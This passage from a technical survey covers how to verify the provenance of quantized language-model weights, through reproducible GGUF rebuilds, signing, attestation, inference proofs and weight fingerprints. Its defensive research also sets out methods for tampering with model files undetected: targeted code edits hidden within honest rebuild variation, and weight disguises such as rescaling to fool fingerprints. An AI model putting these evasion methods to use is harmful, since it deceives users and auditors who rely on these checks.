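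Differences of a few thousandths of a percent have no practical effect on quality, but they changed 141 of the model's tensors. A publisher who wants others to check a file therefore has to publish the matrix itself. The record should also include the matrix's hash, so that nobody can later swap in another matrix.

### When the rebuild nearly matches

If an investigator repeats the quantization and 99.8% of the resulting weights match those in the file, the significance of that match depends on the question the investigator is trying to answer.

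A near match is excellent evidence of descent. Unrelated models with roughly normally distributed weights will share only about 8% of their 4-bit codes by chance. Close relatives are harder to tell apart. The probability that a code changes is about the change in the weight divided by the spacing between codes, so a fine-tuned model whose weights moved by an average of 1% of that spacing would still share about 99% of its codes with the original. An investigator can therefore use a near match to identify a family of models with great confidence, and often the exact member, but should also test the close relatives to see which fits best.

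Even the failed attempt to rebuild the quantized Qwen2.5-7B file supports the claim that it descends from the original weights. The best rebuild matched the file in 170 tensors. llama.cpp presumably leaves 141 tensors unquantized, so the other 29 probably matched byte for byte after quantization.

A near match is much weaker evidence that nobody has tampered with the file, because an attacker can hide changes within the normal variation between computers. Liu and Tsai measured how much an attacker could hide by comparing honest rebuilds of a model with rebuilds they had altered. They expressed each weight's change in standard deviations of its tensor. Switching between builds with and without contraction changed 0.22% of the weights in the Q4_K_M file, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a 4-bit code to the next value moves a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly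 20 times as much.

This suggests a test that counts the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Between honest files, their share ranged from 0.018% to 0.19%, depending on which build environments Liu and Tsai compared. An investigator who doesn't know the environment has to accept anything up to 0.19%. In a model with 1.1 billion quantized weights, an attacker could then alter about two million codes without failing the test. If the investigator knows which two environments are involved but can't recreate the publisher's, the attacker could alter about 200,000.

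These figures are for changes at random positions, and a targeted edit can be harder to detect. Liu and Tsai constructed one that stayed within the honest range on every measure they used. On two of the three prompts they tried, it changed the model's next word to one they had chosen. Better statistics might catch that particular edit, but an attacker who knows the test can design another that passes it. An exact comparison avoids this problem because changing a single code changes the hash.

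### Checking a random sample

Repeating the whole quantization means downloading the source, which for a model with seven billion weights is about 14 gigabytes. An investigator might prefer to check a random sample of blocks. Suppose the file has N blocks, an attacker has altered m of them, and the investigator checks k. The probability of finding at least one altered block is

P = 1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k)

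where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible samples that miss every altered block. With ten blocks, two of them altered and three checked, it is 56/120, so P is about 53%.

For large files, Liu and Tsai use the bounds

1 − e^(−km/N) ≤ P ≤ km/N

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256. If an attacker has altered 100 of them, the lower bound reaches 95% when

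k = ln(20) × N/m ≈ 3.0 × 270,000 ≈ 810,000

That is only 3% of the file. But detecting an attack takes more checks when fewer blocks are altered, and a targeted edit may need to alter very few. With 10,000 altered blocks, about 8,100 checks are enough. With one altered block, P is exactly k/N, so the investigator has to check 95% of the file.

Sampling also saves less than the sample size suggests, because each sampled block needs a proof that it belongs to the published file. With a Merkle tree over all the blocks, each proof takes about 25 hashes, or 800 bytes, so the proofs for 810,000 blocks total 0.65 gigabytes. The investigator also needs the matching source weights. If the developer has published only an ordinary hash of the source, the investigator must download all 14 gigabytes to verify those weights, at which point it makes more sense to repeat the whole quantization. If the developer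 had also published a Merkle root over blocks of the source, the total download would be about 2 gigabytes.

Sampling works only if honest rebuilds agree exactly. Otherwise the investigator will find many blocks that differ for innocent reasons.

### ggufpacker and pull request 25353

ggufpacker, an open-source project, packages the inputs of a GGUF quantization so that other people can rebuild the file exactly. It checks on public servers that different machines produce identical bytes, and publishes the results. In July 2026, the GitHub user theadamdanielsson, who hosts the project, proposed a change to llama.cpp (pull request 25353) that would turn off contraction for the file containing the quantization code. The pull request was still open in September 2026, according to Liu and Tsai, so default builds at that time could still produce different bytes.

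Liu and Tsai relay the project's own account that ggufpacker can rebuild older Q8_0 files exactly but needs a correction for most older files in k-quant formats such as Q4_K. The correction lists the differences between the rebuilt file and the published one. ggufpacker doesn't certify files that need a correction. This is sensible, because a large enough correction could turn any file into any other, and even a small one could contain a deliberate edit. The size of the correction would still help trace descent, because a published file that differs only slightly from the rebuilt one almost certainly came from the same source or a close relative.

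Adopting the pull request would help a lot with new files, but records would still be needed because the rounding code can change between releases and Q8_0 blocks of zeros can still differ between processors. Liu and Tsai propose that the quantizer publish a signed list containing hashes of the source and the importance matrix, along with the recipe, the other components and the build environment. Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantization and report whether they got the same file. Their reports would go into a public log from which nobody can delete entries, so ordinary users could look up a result without downloading the source.

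If all honest rebuilds agree, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false claim, which is a much weaker requirement than trusting the quantizer. But the rebuilders would check only the quantization, so they would reproduce the effects of a malicious source or a badly chosen importance matrix or recipe.

### Quantization on graphics cards

All of this evidence concerns llama.cpp, which quantizes on the CPU even when built to run models on a GPU. Other methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, usually run on the GPU, where the order of additions can depend on the hardware and software. Liu and Tsai did not test these methods and think some may not be exactly repeatable.

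GPTQ seems especially fragile because it passes each rounding error on to later weights, so a tiny difference near the start can change many of the codes that follow. An investigator with the same graphics card, software versions and sample text might still get an exact match. Without them, even a rebuild from the right source weights could differ from the published file in far more than the 0.22% of weights that contraction affected in llama.cpp.

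## Signed records and attested execution

When nobody can repeat a quantization exactly, the best evidence usually comes from the person or machine that did it. Whoever quantized the model can sign a statement about how they made the file. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement can still be false. Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs can reduce the need to rely on the signer's honesty.

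### How model signing works

A signer computes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a standard signature format for models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* how one signature can cover all of a model's files. With the optional public log, the procedure has five steps.

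1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, such as the weights, the configuration and the vocabulary.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay the same.
4. It enters the signature in the log.
5. The user's program hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature.

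OMS works with several kinds of key. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source project Sigstore, recommends a method that avoids long-lived keys. The developer logs in to Sigstore's public signing service with an existing account, and the service issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that account. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model, so there is no permanent key to steal.

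The log in step 4 is a transparency log, a public list that grows but never loses entries. Its operator builds a Merkle tree over the entries and publishes the root. Anyone with the root can check a short proof that the log contains a particular signature. The operator can also prove that a newer tree still contains all the older entries, which would be impossible if the operator had deleted one. A dishonest operator could show different trees to different people, so outsiders need to compare the roots they receive.

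A company can watch the log for signatures in its own name and notice if a rogue insider signs a model. The log also shows that a signature was made before its certificate expired, so users can still verify it years later. But nobody checks whether the logged statements are true, so a signer can log a false one, although they can't quietly withdraw it later.

Users also have to know whose signature to expect. Anyone with an account can get a valid certificate for that account, so a stranger can sign a file called "Qwen" and pass every cryptographic check. Sigstore's verification command therefore requires users to specify the expected identity and the service that authenticated it.

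NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and IBM signs its Granite models. These signatures don't help with most GGUF files, because other people made those. If the quantizer signs the GGUF file, the signature proves that they published those exact bytes, but not that the file came from the named source. A quantizer who starts from the wrong fine-tuned model by mistake will still produce a valid signature, and stronger cryptography wouldn't prevent this. Sigstore describes trusted provenance for machine-learning workflows as a future step.

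### A record that links two files

To link a quantized file to its source, the quantizer has to sign a more specific record, like the list Liu and Tsai propose. The record has to include the quantized file's hash and everything needed to rebuild that file.

Several existing formats can hold at least part of it. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one with a dedicated record for quantization. It is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and submission does not imply the IETF's approval.

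The alternatives come from ordinary software development. in-toto is a framework for signed statements about files, and SLSA provenance is a standard kind of in-toto statement that describes how a file was built. CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for bills of materials, which list the components of a product. The table shows where each item would go.

| Item | Sharif's draft | SLSA provenance | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
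|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source hash | own field | dependency | ancestor of the component | ancestor of the package |
| Quantized hash | own field | subject of the statement | component hash | package or file hash |
| Program and release | name, release and hash of the program | dependency or builder details | build description | linked tool |
| Recipe | name of the type only | build parameters | build description | build parameters |
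| Importance matrix | no field | optional dependency | optional build input | optional build input |
| Build environment | no field | optional parameters | optional build description | optional field |
| Signer | issuer and signature | signature on the statement | optional signature | separate signature |

The draft has no field for the build environment, but the hash of the quantization program partly makes up for this, because programs compiled with different settings normally have different hashes. However, llama.cpp usually keeps its rounding code in a separate library, so a hash of the llama-quantize program alone could miss differences in that code. The hash is also of little use to an investigator who can't get a copy of the same program.

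The draft's example gives the method as "gguf-q4_k_m", which is an incomplete recipe. An investigator can recover the rest from the GGUF header, except for the importance matrix, if one was used. Someone who made a Q4_K_M file with an importance matrix could therefore fill in every field in the draft and still leave others unable to rebuild the file.

SLSA provenance can hold all the necessary information but doesn't require it. Its list of dependencies is explicitly a best effort, so a record that omits the importance matrix is still valid. SLSA adds a distinction between records written by the people who did the work and records generated by a service. At the lowest build level, the person quantizing the model can write the record. At the next level, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service must also keep its signing key out of reach of the user's build steps,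 so a dishonest quantizer would have to break into the service to forge a record.

CycloneDX has an optional signature field and anyone can sign an SPDX file separately, so Sharif is too harsh in objecting that the two formats document a model's lineage without any cryptographic verification. The more serious problem is that a signed bill of materials is still only the signer's account of what happened.

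Another format is probably unnecessary, because SLSA lets a community define a "build type" that fixes what the parameters mean. The llama.cpp developers could define one for GGUF quantization that requires every item in the table, then have llama-quantize write the record automatically.

Sharif's draft uses ECDSA signatures on the P-256 curve throughout, and Sigstore's tools use them by default. If the weaknesses announced in December 2026 affect P-256, as reported, both systems will have to switch algorithms. Sharif already plans to add algorithms that resist quantum computers. Old log entries would keep some of their value because the log's tree depends on SHA-256. Anyone who saved a root before the weaknesses became known can still check that an entry existed when they saved it.

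### Can error limits detect tampering?

The draft's quantization record also includes two error figures for each layer, the maximum absolute error and the mean squared error. According to Sharif, abnormally high errors may indicate that someone modified a layer during quantization. The draft recommends that each implementation set error limits for each quantization method, but suggests no values.

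Its one example is mathematically impossible. If eᵢ is the rounding error of weight i and there are n weights, then

mean squared error = (1/n) Σ eᵢ² ≤ (max |eᵢ|)²

The example layer has a maximum error of 0.0012, so its mean squared error can be at most 0.00000144. The draft gives 0.00003, about 21 times that limit. The figures are presumably placeholders, but they suggest that nobody has tried the scheme on a real model.

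A single error limit for each method wouldn't work well because the errors depend on the size of the weights. If the weights in one tensor are three times as large as those in another, the normal mean squared error is nine times as large. Dividing the error by the variance of the tensor's weights would work better.

This relative error is good at exposing a completely wrong source. In Liu and Tsai's Q4_K_M files, neighbouring 4-bit values are about 0.27 standard deviations apart. If rounding errors are spread evenly between plus and minus half that distance, the relative error is

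0.27² / 12 ≈ 0.006

For two unrelated tensors with the same variance, the error is about 2, more than 300 times the error for the true source. But a closely related source is hard to distinguish from the true one. If fine-tuning moved the weights by about 1% of the quantization spacing, comparing the quantized file with the model from before fine-tuning would raise the error by only about 0.1%.

Deliberate edits are also easy to hide. If an attacker takes a tensor with 16.8 million weights and moves 16,800 randomly chosen codes from the nearest value to the second nearest, the mean squared error rises by about 0.6%. The maximum error may not change, because a wrong code in a finely spaced block can have a smaller error than a correct code in a coarse one.

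Sharif lists quantization attacks among the threats, apparently referring to the one by Egashira and colleagues. Error limits would not stop that attack, because it normally leaves rounding errors no larger than those in an ordinary model.

A user also has to trust the figures or compute them from both files, and anyone with both files can usually attempt a rebuild, which is a much stronger test. The figures would be most useful for methods that are hard to repeat, such as GPTQ, but these methods would need their own limits because GPTQ moves some weights away from the nearest value by design.

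### A chain from developer to user

Suppose a developer releases a model whose manifest has the hash a1. A quantizer converts the weights to a 16-bit GGUF file with hash 5e, then quantizes that to a 4-bit file with hash 7c. A hosting company runs 7c as a paid service, and a user receives a reply. The developer, the quantizer, the hosting company and the user can each make a false statement.

| Who | Statement | Possible lie | What could expose it |
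|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | "We trained a1 ourselves" | a1 is a modified copy of somebody else's model | comparing its weights or outputs with the other model's |
| Quantizer | "I made 5e from a1 and 7c from 5e" | the source was another model, or the quantizer edited 7c afterwards | repeating both steps, or a record from trusted hardware |
| Host | "This reply came from 7c" | a cheaper model wrote it | a record from trusted hardware, or a cryptographic proof |
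| User | "The service gave me this reply" | the user altered the text | the host's signature on the request and reply |

The record also has to cover the conversion from a1 to 5e. The quantizer can list it as a separate step or use a canonical digest that is the same for both 16-bit versions.

A user may lie in a dispute, for example by falsely claiming that a chatbot gave dangerous advice. Sharif's draft has the host sign hashes of the request and the reply together, so the host can't later deny the reply and the user can't pass it off as the reply to a different request.

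Each record in the draft contains a hash of the previous one, so an auditor can start from a reply and work back to the training data. But the draft's procedure for checking the full chain goes from the deployment record to the model's weights and skips the quantization record. The hashes in these two records also can't be compared directly, because the quantization record contains a hash of the quantized file, while the deployment record contains a hash of the deployed weights, which the draft defines elsewhere as a hash of all the tensors. An honest host could therefore appear to be running the wrong model.

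in-toto handles this more carefully. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the expected steps and who may carry out each one. Every step produces a signed list of the files that went in and the files that came out, with their hashes. The verifier then checks that the output of each step is the input of the next. If the host's input is not 7c, verification fails. This catches substitutions between steps, but not a quantizer who lies about what happened during a step.

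More signatures don't remove the need to trust the people who sign. Suppose an investigator thinks the relevant statements are true with probabilities of 99% for the developer, 95% for the quantizer and 90% for the host. If the three are independent, the whole chain is true with probability

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85

A successful rebuild of 7c would raise the quantizer's figure to almost 100% and the total to 89%. The investigator would then get more from checking the host.

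### Attested execution

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that even the computer's owner supposedly can't read or interfere with. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that such features exist in modern CPUs and some AI accelerators. The processor can sign a statement of which program it ran, so the record of a quantization no longer depends only on the quantizer's word. A suitable program would work like this:

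1. The processor loads the program into protected memory and hashes it. This hash is the program's measurement.
2. The program reads the source weights and the importance matrix into protected memory and hashes them.
3. It quantizes the weights and hashes the result.
4. It combines these hashes with the recipe and a random number chosen by the person asking for the record.
5. The processor signs the measurement and the combined value with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.

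The signed value is

D = SHA-256(source hash ‖ matrix hash ‖ recipe ‖ quantized hash ‖ random number)

A verifier recomputes D, checks the manufacturer's certificate and looks up the measurement in a list of approved programs. The random number prevents anyone from presenting an old record as new.

The verifier doesn't have to download the source or repeat the quantization, so this also works for methods that give different results on different hardware. Attestable Builds, a system that Daniel Hugenroth and colleagues presented in 2025, does the same for ordinary software, including programs that are difficult to compile reproducibly. It compiles programs inside a trusted execution environment and signs a record that links the result to the source code. In their tests, this added 42 seconds of start-up time and made builds 14% longer.

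Someone still has to review the program's source code carefully and confirm that the approved measurement belongs to that code, which requires a build that is reproducible or itself attested. But reviewing one quantization program is less work than rebuilding thousands of models. The program has to hash and quantize the same protected copy of the source weights. A common mistake would be to hash the weights file and then read it from disk again to quantize it, because the computer's owner could swap the file in between.

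The same precaution applies when a host runs a model. The measurement covers the program but not weights that the program loads later, so the program must hash those too. A single processor core can compute SHA-256 at very roughly 2 gigabytes per second, so hashing takes about 7 seconds for a 14-gigabyte model and nearly two minutes for a 200-gigabyte one. Hashing on the graphics card can be much faster if the weights are split into chunks under a Merkle tree, because the card can hash many chunks at once. Hashing there also checks the copy that the model will use. The card then needs its own protected memory and attestation, or the computer's owner could change the weights after the check.

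*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), another individual IETF draft, defines a signed receipt for each reply. The receipt contains the model's identity, hashes of the input and output, and data that links it to the hardware's attestation. The draft treats the receipt only as evidence, and a verifier still has to check the hardware's attestation before accepting it. Without that check, the receipt is just the host's own claim. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes this objection to signed receipts in general, because the signer is the party the client suspects of cheating.

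Developers can also use attestation to control where their weights go. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a scheme from OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company. The developer distributes encrypted weights, and a key server releases the decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running an approved program. Every copy in use then has a known origin, provided no approved program exports the decrypted weights. The scheme is still at an early stage. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, but the 91 public tests use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic checks for graphics cards. The scheme also can't help with open-weight models, which anyone can already download.

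All these uses require trusting the manufacturer's keys, the chip's design and firmware, the approved program, and whoever approved it. Song adds that attestation ties a service to particular hardware and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken these protections, and a key extracted from a chip produces signatures that look exactly like genuine ones. Attested execution is therefore more convincing when an independent cloud company owns the machine than when the suspected quantizer keeps it at home.

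### Cryptographic proofs with FlashProve

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced a reply without relying on the chip. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for this purpose. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly switches to another model to save money. A high-quality reply is not reliable evidence that no switch took place.

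FlashProve has two phases (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one exact set of weights. For each request, it then produces a proof that the committed model generated the reply. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, so a company can use FlashProve while keeping its weights secret.

It may seem surprising that anyone can check such a large calculation without repeating it. A simple version of the idea works for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work. To check a claim that AB = C, the verifier picks a random vector r and tests whether

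A(Br) = Cr

If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, calculating AB the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this test takes about 50 million. Proof systems for whole models use more elaborate random checks and combine them with the commitment so that the verifier doesn't need the matrices.

The test relies on exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, rounding can make the two sides differ even when C is correct. FlashProve therefore proves the output of an integer version of the model. So does Sable, a similar system for open-weight models (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*). The table compares the two.

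| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | three Qwen models with 30 to 33 billion weights |
| Longest context | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | about 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |

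The proving times have different baselines, so the table doesn't show that Sable is more efficient. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics card. The commitment takes 39 minutes and then covers about 16 million requests. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At its reported speed, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

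Proving every reply would still be too expensive for most services, but a provider could prove a sample. Suppose it secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of replies, and a client demands proofs for 100 replies chosen at random after receiving them. The chance that at least one of the 100 came from the cheaper model is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

and the provider couldn't produce a valid proof for it, as long as the proof covers the whole reply.

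Solberg points out that FlashProve's default setting checks only one token of the reply, the model's top choice after the given text. An optional setting checks every token but accepts some that aren't the top choice. Neither setting verifies random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers. Sable checks all generated tokens, the sampling, and whether the reply stopped where it should.

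An honest provider can also fail the check if it runs the model in the usual floating-point arithmetic. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. This is what one would expect. On one set of texts, the integer model's top choice differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions. If such disagreements were independent and equally common in replies, a 100-token reply would match throughout with probability

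0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

or about one in 1,100. A provider who wants exact proofs therefore has to serve the integer model, which may be less accurate. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has a perplexity 8.3% higher than the original.

Song proposes avoiding this by checking the floating-point calculation directly, with a tolerance for rounding. The prover commits to the intermediate results, and the proof covers a random sample of them. If a share σ of the computation is bad, k samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, that is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds with a probability of at most about 2⁻⁴¹. But this guarantee only applies if at least half of the computation is bad, which is the default threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes almost seven times as many samples for the same guarantee.

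Anthropic warns that the FlashProve paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code may not match exactly, Help Net Security reports. Infobae notes that the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. According to Ticong, Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its Claude services.

Even a valid proof only connects a reply to a commitment. It doesn't show how the provider obtained the committed weights. A company could take a model whose licence forbids commercial use, quantize it, rename it and publish a commitment to the result, and all its proofs would still be valid.

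In Anthropic's own test, the committed weights came from a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had published. The proofs show that replies came from an integer model built on that version, but not whether the third party quantized Meta's weights faithfully. Checking that requires a signed record, a rebuild or a comparison of the weights.

With an open model, outsiders can check part of this link for Sable. Its commitment is an ordinary Merkle root, and a deterministic program produces the integer model from the 16-bit weights. Anyone can run that program on the developer's release and see whether the resulting root matches. FlashProve's commitment includes random values to hide the weights, so an outsider can't recompute it from a public file unless the provider reveals those values.

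For secret weights, a provider could in principle prove the quantization step as well. It would commit to the full-precision source and to the quantized copy, then prove that each decoded weight is within half a quantization step of its source value. This would rule out most false claims about the source, but a closely related model whose weights round to the same codes would also pass. The verifier would still need independent evidence of where the source came from, such as the developer's signature on the source commitment.

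## Inferring descent from the weights

When a quantizer leaves no record and nobody can repeat the quantization exactly, an investigator who has both files can still decode the weights to ordinary numbers and measure how similar they are. A weight fingerprint is a summary of a model's weights designed for this comparison. Unlike a hash, it should change only slightly when the weights change slightly, but it should still be very different for an unrelated model.

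### Comparing weight by weight

The simplest measure treats each tensor as a long list of numbers and computes the cosine similarity of corresponding lists:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

The cosine between two lists of weights is 1 if the lists are proportional. It is close to 0 if they are unrelated and their entries average about zero, as they usually do in large weight matrices. The squared rounding errors in a 4-bit copy add up to about 0.6% of the sum of the squared weights, so the copy's cosine with its source is about 1/√1.006, or 0.997. Two unrelated tensors with 16.8 million weights each typically have a cosine of about 0.0002 by chance, so they are easy to tell apart from a tensor and its copy.

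Comparing weights directly can also identify which model in a family a file came from. If fine-tuning moved the weights by only 1% of the quantization spacing, a fixed error limit can't separate the fine-tuned model from its base. Comparing the file with both models works better because the two comparisons contain the same rounding errors, so most of the random variation cancels out. In a tensor of 16.8 million weights, the remaining difference is about 70 times what chance would produce, so an investigator with both models needs only one tensor to tell which one the file came from.

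This method works only if the weights line up, and reordering the hidden units breaks that alignment. When Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined several reorderings of Llama-3.1-8B in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, the cosine similarity with the original fell to 0.04. Pruning whole rows and columns causes the same problem. Models that other researchers had pruned from Llama-2-7B scored only 0.02 to 0.03 against it.

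### A fingerprint that survives reordering

Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, build a fingerprint from quantities that reordering can't change. They take them from the attention layers, which determine how much each word draws on every other word. Inside the model, a word is a row of numbers x, its hidden state. An attention layer multiplies x by a query matrix W_Q, multiplies another word's hidden state y by a key matrix W_K, and takes the dot product of the results. Ignoring word positions for now, the score is

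(x W_Q)(y W_K)ᵀ = x A yᵀ, where A = W_Q W_Kᵀ

An attacker can disguise the two matrices by multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix C and W_K by C⁻ᵀ, the transpose of its inverse. This has no effect on A, because C cancels:

(W_Q C)(W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = A

The attacker can also change the coordinates of the hidden state, for example by listing its numbers in a different order. Each x becomes xP, where P is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that PPᵀ is the identity. To keep the output the same, the attacker replaces W_Q with PᵀW_Q and W_K with PᵀW_K. The new A is

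A′ = PᵀW_Q W_KᵀP = PᵀAP

This has different entries but the same singular values and eigenvalues. The singular values say how much a matrix stretches space along certain perpendicular directions. Any matrix can be written as A = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ contains the singular values. Then

A′ = (PᵀU) Σ (PᵀV)ᵀ

which has the same form and the same Σ. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some vector v satisfies Av = λv. In that case

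A′(Pᵀv) = PᵀAPPᵀv = PᵀAv = λ(Pᵀv)

so λ is an eigenvalue of A′ too. For example, let A have the rows (3, 1) and (0, 2). Swapping the two coordinates gives a matrix with the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). All four entries have changed, but both matrices have the eigenvalues 3 and 2 and the singular values 3.26 and 1.84.

Quantization does change the singular values, but only by a limited amount. If it turns A into A + E, Weyl's inequality says that every singular value σᵢ satisfies

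|σᵢ(A + E) − σᵢ(A)| ≤ ‖E‖

where ‖E‖, the spectral norm, is the most that E stretches any vector of length 1. The largest singular value is the most that A stretches such a vector. Adding E changes the length of each result by at most ‖E‖, so the maximum can't move further than that. The same argument covers the other singular values, because σᵢ is the largest number s for which A stretches every unit vector in some i-dimensional subspace by at least s.

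Suppose rounding turns the rows of the example into (3.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 1.9). The error has a spectral norm of 0.2, and the singular values become 3.31 and 1.75. They have moved by 0.06 and 0.09, well within the limit. In a real model, the rounding happens in W_Q and W_K, so E combines both errors:

E = E_Q W_Kᵀ + W_Q E_Kᵀ + E_Q E_Kᵀ

If each error has at most 5% of the spectral norm of its matrix, ‖E‖ is at most about 10% of ‖W_Q‖·‖W_K‖.

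Eigenvalues have a weaker guarantee, because a small error E can move an eigenvalue by up to about ‖E‖ times a factor called its condition number. In the first eight layers of Llama-2-7B, Zhang and colleagues found average condition numbers between 21 and 35, with one at 931. But when they compared the model with two fine-tuned versions, the eigenvalues had moved much less than these worst cases allow.

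The SELF fingerprint consists of the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues from each of the first eight layers, for a total of 4,096 numbers. SELF scales each list to length 1 and adds up the absolute differences between two models' lists. It treats a sum below 24 as a sign of descent.

### Position encoding and rescaling

Most current language models rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on the words' positions. For two words k places apart, the score becomes

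x W_Q R_k W_Kᵀ yᵀ

where R_k is a rotation. A therefore gives the exact score only for k = 0, when a word attends to itself. It still works as a fingerprint, because a change of hidden coordinates turns it into PᵀAP as before. The row rearrangement in GGUF conversion has no effect either, since it reorders queries and keys in the same way.

The rotation also restricts the attacker, because C must now satisfy C R_k = R_k C for every distance k to leave the model's output unchanged. Most matrices do not meet this condition. Zhang and colleagues tested their disguises on OPT-1.3B, an older model that adds a learned vector for each position instead of using rotations. Reordering moved the fingerprint by 0.005 and multiplying by C moved it by at most 0.026, which confirms the algebra for that kind of model.

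Another disguise does defeat a comparison of A. Before each attention layer, a normalization layer multiplies every coordinate of the hidden state by its own weight. An attacker can divide these weights by arbitrary factors and multiply the matching rows of the attention layer's input matrices, including W_Q and W_K, by the same factors. The output stays the same, but A becomes SAS, where S is a diagonal matrix of the factors, and the singular values change. The same change is a legitimate part of quantization when AWQ builds its scaling factors into the normalization weights, so comparing A directly could fail to match an AWQ copy to its original. An investigator can avoid the problem by multiplying the normalization weights back into W_Q and W_K before computing A.

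### How three methods compare

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use a much simpler summary called Trace. For each weight matrix, they take the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which gives a curve across the model's layers for each of seven types of matrix. Trace is the average correlation between two models' curves. Rounding to 4 bits raises the curve by about 0.3% everywhere, which doesn't change the correlation. Pruning also has little effect, because the smallest 30% of normally distributed weights contribute only about 1.5% of the sum of squares.

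Tang and colleagues' method, TrFP, runs both models on the same 200 texts and follows the hidden state of the last token from layer to layer. At each layer it records three numbers:

- the length of the layer's update, relative to the hidden state before it
- how much this ratio has changed since the previous layer
- how far the hidden state has moved from its starting point

None of these depends on the order of the coordinates. TrFP standardizes the numbers, computes the cosine similarity for each text and layer, and treats an average of 0.5 or more as a sign of descent.

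The table shows the scores for models that do descend from the one they were compared with, except in the last row.

| Change | SELF distance (related if below 24) | Trace | TrFP (related if at least 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization | 0.004 to 0.016 | 1.000 | 0.83 to 0.92 (GPTQ) |
| Pruning | 2.8 to 23.3 | 1.000 | 0.88 or higher |
| Merging | 2.1 to 2.2 | 1.000 | 0.80 to 0.81 |
| Reordering | 0.005 | not tested | 0.997 or higher |
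| Closest independent pair | 34.5 | 0.62 | below 0.5 |

SELF's quantization results look suspiciously good. The 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B have the same distance, 0.0041, and those of Llama-2-7B both have 0.0156. Rounding errors should be roughly 16 times as large at 4 bits as at 8, so the test may not have measured the quantized weights at all. These figures are therefore poor evidence that SELF handles quantization well, though the mathematics still suggests that it should.

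Pruning brought SELF close to failure, as one pruned model scored 23.3 against a threshold of 24. Zhang and colleagues chose that threshold because it gave the best accuracy, 99.6%, on a benchmark of 65 models, so accuracy on new models may be lower. The main failure on that benchmark was a merged model with only a small share of TinyLlama's weights.

Trace clearly separates descendants from other models. The lowest score for two models with a shared base was 0.997, and the highest for any other pair was 0.930. It is worse at identifying models that one developer trained separately in different sizes. Such pairs outscored independent ones only 85% of the time, and some of their scores were unstable. The score for the two sizes of Gemma fell from 0.62 to 0.03 after Chen and colleagues added a little random noise to the weights.

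Chen and colleagues list Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B as separately trained relatives, with a Trace score of 0.87, but this label may be wrong. Another method, which aligns the weights before comparing them, gave this pair 0.67 and no other pair in the group more than 0.09. This suggests that Mixtral inherited weights from a Mistral model. If so, a Trace threshold of 0.99 would miss a real descendant.

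Trace is also easy to fool on purpose. An attacker can double W_Q and halve W_K in some layers and do the reverse in others. This distorts both curves but leaves A and the model's output unchanged.

Chen and colleagues propose a second score, which compares the main directions of two models' matrices to tell close relatives apart. Compared with Qwen2.5-7B, its official instruction-tuned version scored 0.823, an 8-bit copy scored 0.947, and a 4-bit copy scored only 0.357. Rounding to 4 bits therefore lowered the score more than instruction tuning did, so the score is a poor way to identify which fine-tuned version a 4-bit file came from. Comparing the weights directly is better if they line up.

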